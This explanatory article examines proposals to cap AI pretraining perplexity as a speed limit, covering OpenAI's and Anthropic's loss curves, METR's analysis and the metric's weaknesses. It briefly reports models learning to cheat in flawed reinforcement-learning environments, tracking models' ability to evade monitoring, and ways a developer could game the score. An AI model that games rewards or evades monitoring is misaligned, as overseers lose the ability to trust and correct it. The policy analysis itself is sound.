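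*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses that Pachocki himself admitted. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and they miss progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go either, since some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a file.

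The second weakness matters most for setting a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Anyone setting a limit of 0.70 would therefore be guessing which abilities appear just below it.

Perplexity is an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds human ability. Even small language models predict text better than people do, although people long remained better at most other things. A model's lead over people in prediction is therefore a poor guide to its lead in hacking or research.

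### Seven times faster, or two years late

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of OpenAI's scores, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, two days after OpenAI released them. The data covered 13 models tested on the same hidden text. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

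The difference would matter to anyone setting a limit. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, would take a developer about three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

But the acceleration may not last. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). The scores fit this explanation fairly well, since GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its hidden test set is small.

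METR's researchers also offered a hypothesis for why broader indexes of capability do not show the same break. In a note of 5 December, they suggested that models differ in how well they use a long output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Perplexity tests one prediction at a time, whereas a model solving a hard problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

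### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also published Anthropic's loss curve and raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

He first objects that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

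| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These are strong examples, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's private index, just as they cannot check OpenAI's private code.

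Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If frontier developers are similar, capping perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because a company that can't improve its pretraining has more reason to work on everything else.

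Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite if the test text contains such a word.

An auditor would spot that trick easily, but less obvious ones exist because perplexity rises sharply when a model is confidently wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always get the better (lower) score. For example, a model that predicts nine words out of ten correctly, giving each a probability of 0.99, but gives the correct tenth word only 0.0001, has a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that predicts only eight correctly, at 0.7 each,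 and gives the other two correct words 0.2 each has a perplexity of about 1.8. A limit on perplexity would therefore apply to the second model first, although it is wrong twice as often.

The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model can learn to cheat if the task it practises on rewards cheating. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. This objection applies to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the companies' positions are closer than headlines about a rejected speed limit suggest.

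Kaplan also wants developers to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already included figures on this speedup, the oversight of the company's agents, and its use of computing power.

Each company's preference also suits its position. A ceiling helps a company that is behind to catch up, and OpenAI was at best even with Anthropic in November. But this doesn't make Kaplan's objections wrong, and Pachocki had conceded the main one.

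By publishing, both companies revealed information about their capabilities to competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's curve included three unreleased models, the latest from November and markedly more capable than its best model on sale. In the race models, news that a competitor is close can lead a developer to take more risks, so even figures published to help slow the race could speed it up.

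### Different meanings for the same number

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer described how people can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. Their example was a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. The trappers did not need to care about evolution as long as they recorded where and when they caught each animal.

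Star and Griesemer called the specimens, forms and maps that these groups shared "boundary objects", meaning things that groups use jointly but understand differently. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of California.

Perplexity already works this way for exchanging information. Pachocki treats OpenAI's curve as a record of growing intelligence, and METR's researchers treat it as evidence about the speed of progress. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. They published and discussed the figures without having to settle these differences first.

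A limit is more demanding because it obliges someone to stop. Suppose developers A and B agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 on a common test. A understands this as a promise to hold back AI capability in general, while B thinks it covers only pretraining. Neither has reason to notice the difference while both are above 0.70. When they reach 0.70, B moves its computers to reinforcement learning and releases a much more capable model with the same loss. A concludes that B has cheated and resumes pretraining. B, which has kept the agreement as it understood it, then sees A break it.

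B's improvement could be large. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index but have almost the same loss. The disagreement over meaning causes harm when the limit starts to restrict the companies, which is also when the models are most capable and each company has the most to lose by waiting.

A and B could agree on what a score means and still be wrong. If both believed that any model above 0.70 was safe, their mental models would be similar but inaccurate, and neither would look hard for dangers that arise in reinforcement learning.

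There is no agreed scale of AI capability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the intervals on such scales have no clear meaning. A rise from 127 to 137 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 137 to 147, and equal falls in loss need not reflect equal increases in ability. Companies therefore can't simply express how much smarter a system is than people as a score.

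They could instead agree on what each will do at a given score, much as the naval captains agreed on signals without agreeing on why they were there. A and B might both promise that at 0.70 they will stop pretraining, freeze their spending on reinforcement learning and let an evaluator inspect their computers. They could do this even if A regarded the score as a kind of IQ and B regarded it as an accounting convention. Each would still have to believe that the other's score was genuine.

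Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set for all frontier developers. Auditors would also need to read the companies' training methods and data for signs that the test had been gamed, and perhaps train the models a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside checker, according to The Rupture Brief, although Pachocki has elsewhere called for outside enforcement. Kaplan's post includes evaluators who work inside the companies.

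Larsen and colleagues point out that even if all companies obeyed a limit on perplexity, they would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that left the agreement could use them all at once and quickly make up most of the lost progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and the companies could add other measures later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods, but a company can hide an unused idea much more easily than a finished model.
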